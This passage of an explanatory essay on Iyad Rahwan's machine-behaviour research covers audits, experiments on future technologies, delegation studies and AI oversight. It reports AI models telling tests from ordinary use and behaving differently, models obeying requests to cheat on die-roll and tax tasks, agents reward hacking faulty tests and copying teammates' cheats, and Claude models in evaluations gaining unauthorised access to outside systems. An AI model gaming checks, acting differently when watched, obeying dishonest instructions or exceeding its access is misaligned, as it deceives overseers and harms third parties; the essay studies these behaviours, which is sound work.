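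He therefore imagined a profession of algorithm auditors, who would test a system on chosen cases and judge its outputs against a standard set in advance. An auditor could send a hiring program pairs of job applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Another could test a driverless car in simulated traffic to see whether it protects its passengers at the expense of cyclists. Companies might want such audits. Rahwan and Cebrian suggested in their Nautilus essay that consumers could come to demand certified algorithms, as some already demand certified supply chains.

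Auditors from outside a company face legal risks. To study how an online shop sets its prices, they may have to create fake customers, which can break the site's terms of service and possibly the law. When the *Nature* paper came out, co-author Alan Mislove was among the plaintiffs challenging part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for this reason.

Rahwan also saw a weakness in the audits. A driverless car might recognise a simulation, for instance because it contains far more ethical dilemmas than ordinary traffic, and drive differently during the test. Some cars had "defeat devices" that worked similarly, letting them pass official emissions tests and then weakening the emissions controls on the road. Somebody had to design those devices, but a system that learns could come to distinguish a test from ordinary driving without anyone intending it. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that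 leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do.

Rahwan's answer was to keep auditing systems after their release, partly with programs that monitor other programs. Such a program could continuously measure the bias in a news feed and raise an alarm when it passed a set level. Under continuous monitoring, a system gains nothing from detecting a test. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has begun. In the carmaker example, the regulator would discover Maker B's pattern by counting pedestrian deaths. Tests before release are therefore still necessary, even if a system might detect them.

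### Is testing from outside enough?

Many researchers who work on AI audits think an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. For example, if a system fails dangerously once in every million uses, an auditor who tries 100,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the public uses that system ten million times a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day.

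An auditor with access to the model's internals could search for what triggers the failure instead of waiting for the failure to occur. They could also look for the internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Outside testing has no equivalent, because adding more test cases does not help if the model can recognise them all as tests.

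Rahwan's position leaves room for interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Mechanism is one of the four questions, and he and his colleagues call for more work on it. In 2017 he also accepted that auditors would benefit from explanations that people can understand. But he has defended outside testing with a weak comparison. He and Cebrian wrote that nobody can certify an AI system as ethical from its source code, any more than they could certify a person as good from a brain scan. Courts and employers judge people by their conduct partly because they have no better option, whereas scientists can dissect and modify AI systems far more easily than living things, as Rahwan and his colleagues note in the *Nature* paper.

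Outside observation would still be necessary even with access to a system's internals. Nobody could learn how a trading program will interact with thousands of rivals by inspecting that program alone, and no model contains the information that Maker B's customers live in city centres. Outsiders also need a company's cooperation to look inside its system, but they can observe much of what the system does without it. A regulator that can demand access should therefore use both methods, while journalists and academics will mostly have to rely on observation.

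### Does talk of machine agency let people off?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, objects to describing machines as agents in the sense that matters for blame. As Rahwan summarised her view for Quanta Magazine, giving agency to machines takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. In Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson explained why a machine cannot take over that responsibility. Societies hold people responsible through penalties, which work because people do not want to be isolated, lose face or lose money. A robot can produce the words "I don't like to be alone", but isolating it does not punish it. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), the slides for a keynote in Cyprus, Bryson added that companies' AI is now often used to "blur accountability".

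Rahwan replied that the word "behaviour" does not imply free will, since biologists use it for ants and single-celled organisms. The *Nature* paper compares machines to dogs. When a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible, but studying how dogs behave still helps people predict bites. Bryson defines an agent as anything that brings about change, including a chemical agent, and reserves the term "moral agent" for those whom a society holds responsible. She and Rahwan hardly disagree on this point, since the machines he describes are agents only in the first sense.

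Her objection applies more strongly to how Rahwan has promoted the field. In the MIT Media Lab article he speaks of "the rise of machines with agency" and does not mention the people responsible for them. The comparison with dogs also understates companies' responsibility, because a dog's owner did not design the dog, while a carmaker chose the software, tested it and decided to sell it. A company could even use Rahwan's premise that nobody can derive a machine's behaviour from its design to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

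Behavioural evidence is the best answer to that excuse. Once an audit has shown Maker B that its cars kill twice as many pedestrians as a rival's on the same roads, the company cannot claim that next year's deaths surprised it. Bryson defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility. Audits help with this, but they do not identify who approved the design or what that person knew. Investigators would have to learn that from the company's records. Bryson also described a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent helped people understand it and made it seem less autonomous. If that result holds up, researchers who report only what a machine does could strengthen the impression that nobody is in charge of it.

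### Experiments on technologies that are not here yet

Auditors need a working system to audit, and by the time they have one it may be hard to change. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980, noting that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. Rahwan's response is science fiction science, a method that uses controlled experiments to study how people behave in a simulation of a future technology. He lectured on it at the University of Queensland, according to UQ AI Research Network's *Science Fiction Science* (2025), and explained it again in his September 2026 interview with BIFOLD. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon give the full account in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, published in *Nature* in August 2025.

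The simplest simulation is a written description or a picture, as in the Moral Machine, which they count as an early example. Researchers can also build a mock phone app, use virtual reality, or have a hidden person play the machine. In one experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, while experimenters watched through cameras and controlled its decisions and replies. Many participants obeyed even when the instructions made them uncomfortable, according to *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, a March 2026 Nautilus essay by the same three authors.

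In a full experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the future. They might vary what the technology can do, how it looks or which rules govern it, and compare how people respond. Where possible, they measure what people do as well as what they say, because people often misjudge how they would act.

The essay proposes a new experiment, based on a Ted Chiang story about digital pets called digients. A participant spends an hour teaching a digient words and solving puzzles with it, and earns $20. The participant then learns that the digient is due for deletion and has three options:

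- let the deletion go ahead and keep the $20
- pay $10 to move the digient to a permanent server
- sell it to a company with vague intentions and gain another $5

Someone who cared only about money would sell and leave with $25. Participants who choose deletion give up $5, perhaps because they distrust the buyer, and those who save the digient give up $15. The researchers could change the price of saving it to $2 or $18 to estimate how much people would give up. They could also have some digients express a fear of deletion, or tell some participants that 90% of others had saved theirs. If they assigned participants to these groups at random, they could compare the results to measure how much the plea or the social pressure mattered.

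The design is clever, but it differs greatly from the story, where owners have raised their digients for years and must pay a substantial sum to save them. Participants would be spending money they had earned an hour earlier, and some might suspect that no permanent server exists. The experiment could show that people become attached to a machine surprisingly fast, but it would show much less about what they would do after years together.

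Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge such gaps and try to limit the method to technologies it suits. They prefer ones that are close to arriving, and suggest at least level 4 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness, meaning a small-scale prototype exists. The effects should appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment, and should not transform all of society at once. For example, researchers could ask whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but could hardly measure how the stigma attached to rejected traits would change over decades. For AI, Rahwan and colleagues recommend narrow applications such as automated medical triage over scenarios in which it remakes civilisation.

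These limits rule out experiments on some of the effects that people most want to foresee. The paper opens with a hypothetical in which scientists had predicted what social media would do to mental health and democracy. A laboratory version of social media might have shown that users compare themselves with more successful people, or that outrage holds their attention. But political polarisation develops over years among millions of users, so under the paper's guidelines it would have been a poor subject for an experiment.

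The authors acknowledge that even a suitable experiment can mislead in three ways. People may not know how they would feel in an unfamiliar future. The real technology may turn out differently, as happened with surveys from about 20 years ago on using nanotechnology to enhance the mind. Society may also change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations help only with the first problem, and they may nudge participants towards the experimenters' vision of the future. The authors also worry that policymakers will trust exact-looking numbers too much.

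It is still unclear how well the method predicts what people will do. The paper counts research on driverless cars and on cooperation with machines as successes mainly because the topics became important and the driverless-car studies informed policy debates. It does not compare what participants did in the simulations with what people did once the technology arrived. Such comparisons are becoming possible for cooperation with machines, now that many people deal with AI agents, but they remain difficult for crash rules because passengers in driverless taxis do not choose the rules. Researchers could make future comparisons easier by publishing specific predictions in advance and checking them once the technology is in use.

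## Living with AI agents: delegation, safeguards and who stays in charge

Many people now hand work to AI agents, systems that take actions for a user. In his September 2026 interview with BIFOLD, Rahwan named the two risks that concern him most. One is moral distancing, or feeling less responsible for a wrong because someone or something else does it. The other is that developers test agents one at a time and then release them in crowds. He and his colleagues have run experiments on moral distancing, and a November 2026 study tests what happens when agents are in crowds.

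### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Iyad Rahwan was one of the two senior authors. The second author, Zoe Rahwan, studies ethical decision-making.

The main experiments used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

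| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting every roll correctly | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | Rules that matched every report to the roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | Choosing the honest dataset out of three | About 50% |
| A program with a goal the participant set on a dial | "Maximize accuracy", one of seven settings | About 15% |

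In a second study of 801 people, 205 reported the rolls themselves and the other 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and the honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out how to lie. But honesty also fell to 75% when people wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected, because those lies were as explicit as lying in person. Delegation alone seems to have reduced honesty by about 20 percentage points, and vaguer instructions by up to 60 more.

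The figure for the dial depends partly on how the researchers counted. Only one of its seven settings was honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about the rate observed. But they were not choosing at random, since between a third and a half of the cheaters, or roughly 28% to 42% of everyone who used the dial, picked the setting for maximum profit. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

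### What people ask for and what agents do

The lowest honesty rate came from participants who instructed an AI agent with a dial, an interface unlike the one most people use today. In the third study, 390 participants instead wrote instructions in their own words, once for a person and once for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, much the same share as with rules, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the chatbot for more cheating than the person. In the BIFOLD interview, Rahwan gives the example of telling an agent to "maximise the profit", which is a written version of a dial setting. People can write such an instruction, but most participants in the third study asked for honesty.

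People and machines differed much more in how they responded to dishonest requests. The researchers recruited another 975 people to act as agents and paid them extra for following instructions. These people fully obeyed 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Replacing human agents with GPT-4 would more than double full cheating, even if people asked for it no more often.

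The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4 declared no income in 61% of cases and human agents in 26%. Both declared all the income in 35% of cases. The remaining 39% of human agents declared part of it, which GPT-4 rarely did. Rahwan told BIFOLD that AI agents comply with unethical instructions far more readily than people would. In the tax game this was true of full cheating, but people were no more likely than GPT-4 to be completely honest.

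Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, short messages meant to discourage cheating. One appealed to fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations. In the die-roll task, the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. A developer who relied on such bans would have to foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results may not hold for current ones.

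### From die rolls to the workplace

Cheating in the die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and they had no colleagues, manager or customers to answer to. An employee who cheats through an agent might gain a bonus or lose a job. Agents can also keep records of their instructions, and Köbis and colleagues accept that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

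Vague goals led to the most cheating in the experiments, and they are common in workplaces. The paper mentions a rent-setting program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the program's maker over alleged price-fixing. The case illustrates how a profit goal might lead to illegal conduct, but it doesn't show whether the landlords who used the program wanted that.

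In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If customers choose the same way, companies that sell honest agents could lose business. The experiments give good reason to expect some moral distancing at work, especially when a user can set a goal without asking how the agent will reach it. They don't show how much fraud this distancing will cause.

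Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or making it the default. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. People may feel differently about a task that takes several hours.

### Agents that copy one another

Rahwan expects the most important failures to be collective. Agents may imitate one another, settle on the same strategies and amplify each other's mistakes, and he told BIFOLD that "no amount of individual testing catches this". Two months later, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments on one such failure, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

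Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed. They cheated if they wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

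Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each program marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 attempts, so the spread depends on the task as well as the neighbours. It also depends on the model. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat,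 it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

When a cheat is accepted, other agents see a method that works and a sign that the system tolerates it. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents could still see the method, and most still used it.

These results support Rahwan's warning, since a model that seldom cheated alone cheated almost every time after seeing a teammate get away with it. But they also show that he overstated the limits of individual testing. In several experiments, Vaid planted the record and watched how each agent responded, which a developer could do with a single agent before release. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests made 30 of 68 agents cheat when working alone. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal how thousands of pricing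 agents might drive up prices together, because that depends on how they respond to one another. Such cases seem to require the tests of whole populations and markets that Rahwan calls for.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

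### Three conditions for deployment

Rahwan gave BIFOLD three conditions for using autonomous systems responsibly. The first is that developers should have evidence of how a type of system affects people's behaviour before they deploy it at scale. The evidence could come from experiments, including his science fiction science, or from field trials. His own delegation studies show how hard this would be. His team began them in 2022 and published them in September 2025, by which time the models they had tested were no longer the newest. Meeting the condition would require much faster research or slower releases.

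The second condition is that responsibility should stay visible, so that people find it hard to get a result without taking responsibility for how it was achieved. Suppose someone asks an agent to reduce their tax bill. The agent could show that its plan leaves out $2,000 of income and refuse to continue until the user approves that step. The user would then have to make an explicit choice instead of just setting a vague goal, and people in the die-roll task were far more honest when they had to write explicit rules. The experiments did not test such an approval screen, though, and users might learn to click through it. Rahwan also wants clear liability rules and logs that auditors can check.

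The third condition is reversibility. Rahwan prefers deployments that people can undo, because forecasts will often be wrong. But he told BIFOLD that the effects on behaviour "entrench quickly". A company can switch off an agent in minutes, but its staff may by then have forgotten how to do the work. Agents' own behaviour is easier to reset. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

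The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires parts of the second and third conditions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Many ordinary office agents fall outside this class. For high-risk systems, the Act requires testing before sale, automatic logs and a way for a person to override or stop the system. These duties take effect in stages. The Act does not require experiments on how delegation changes users' behaviour. Makers must correct or withdraw high-risk products that break the rules, but they need not show in advance that society could undo a deployment.

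### Seat belts, traffic laws and AI police

Rahwan sounded more relaxed in an interview at a behavioural science conference in Abu Dhabi, published in May 2025 as The National's *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'*. He pointed out that people have kept control of machines stronger and faster than they are. Cars came with traffic lights, speed limits and safety standards. Machines that speed up thinking will need "the seat belts and the traffic laws" too, he said, so that they do not take away people's agency. The comparison is a good answer to those who think controlling a technology means stopping it. But people drove cars for decades before governments required seat belts, the kind of delay Rahwan's first condition should prevent.

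He expected AI to do much of the enforcement, with "artificial intelligence systems policing those systems". The idea goes back to the monitoring programs in his 2017 paper on society-in-the-loop. He credited these "oversight programs" to Amitai and Oren Etzioni and compared them to spam filters with a much wider scope. Automated oversight is attractive when agents take more actions than any person could read.

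In one of Vaid's experiments, a small trial of AI policing, an AI reviewer read each agent's code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there also cheated. AI police may therefore be good at catching violations but fail to stop them spreading. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

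Rahwan told The National, "I don't think machines will take over." He said people would set AI systems against each other and "always be the ones in charge". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which he had co-written four years earlier, seems to point the other way. It proves that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses a program that runs a second program to the end and then does harm. Predicting the harm would require determining whether the second program ever ends, which Turing showed no procedure can do in every case. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Rahwan said that observers might not know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had already stopped it, which would make the program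 "unusable".

The paper is about a perfect guarantee covering every possible program, whereas Rahwan's forecast is about systems that people will choose to build and supervise. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objected that engineers can design a particular system so that they can check it. But Rahwan's "always" is still more confident than his own paper allows. Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that approximate checks with a small error rate were possible, but they said it was not obvious that the practical safety of today's software would extend to a superintelligence, where a single error could be catastrophic.

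Developers have also had trouble containing much weaker systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models it was testing had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic found a fourth case in September that its AI-run search of 141,000 transcripts had initially missed. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, so these cases are poor evidence that machines will take over, but they show that both human precautions and AI systems used to police other AI can fail.

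### Machine culture

Machines could change how people think even if people stay in charge of them. Rahwan told The National that someone with a map on their phone may no longer need to remember the way, and that people are adapting their culture and language to technology. In October 2024 he discussed such changes on the podcast Many Minds. The conversation covered art, the game of Go and cultural diversity, according to the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's *The rise of machine culture* (2024).

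*Machine Culture*, a paper Rahwan co-wrote with Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. It describes culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection, and argues that AI now affects all three. Image generators combine ideas in new ways, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems influence which books, songs and people someone comes across.

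Researchers used a Go program that plays better than any human to score the decisions of professional players. The scores hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied the machine, but they also began to make moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players.

Go is a favourable case because every game has a winner, so players can tell whether a borrowed idea works. Few parts of culture have such a clear test, and even a clear test can reward the wrong thing. The agents in Vaid's teams, for example, learned to cheat from work that had passed a test.
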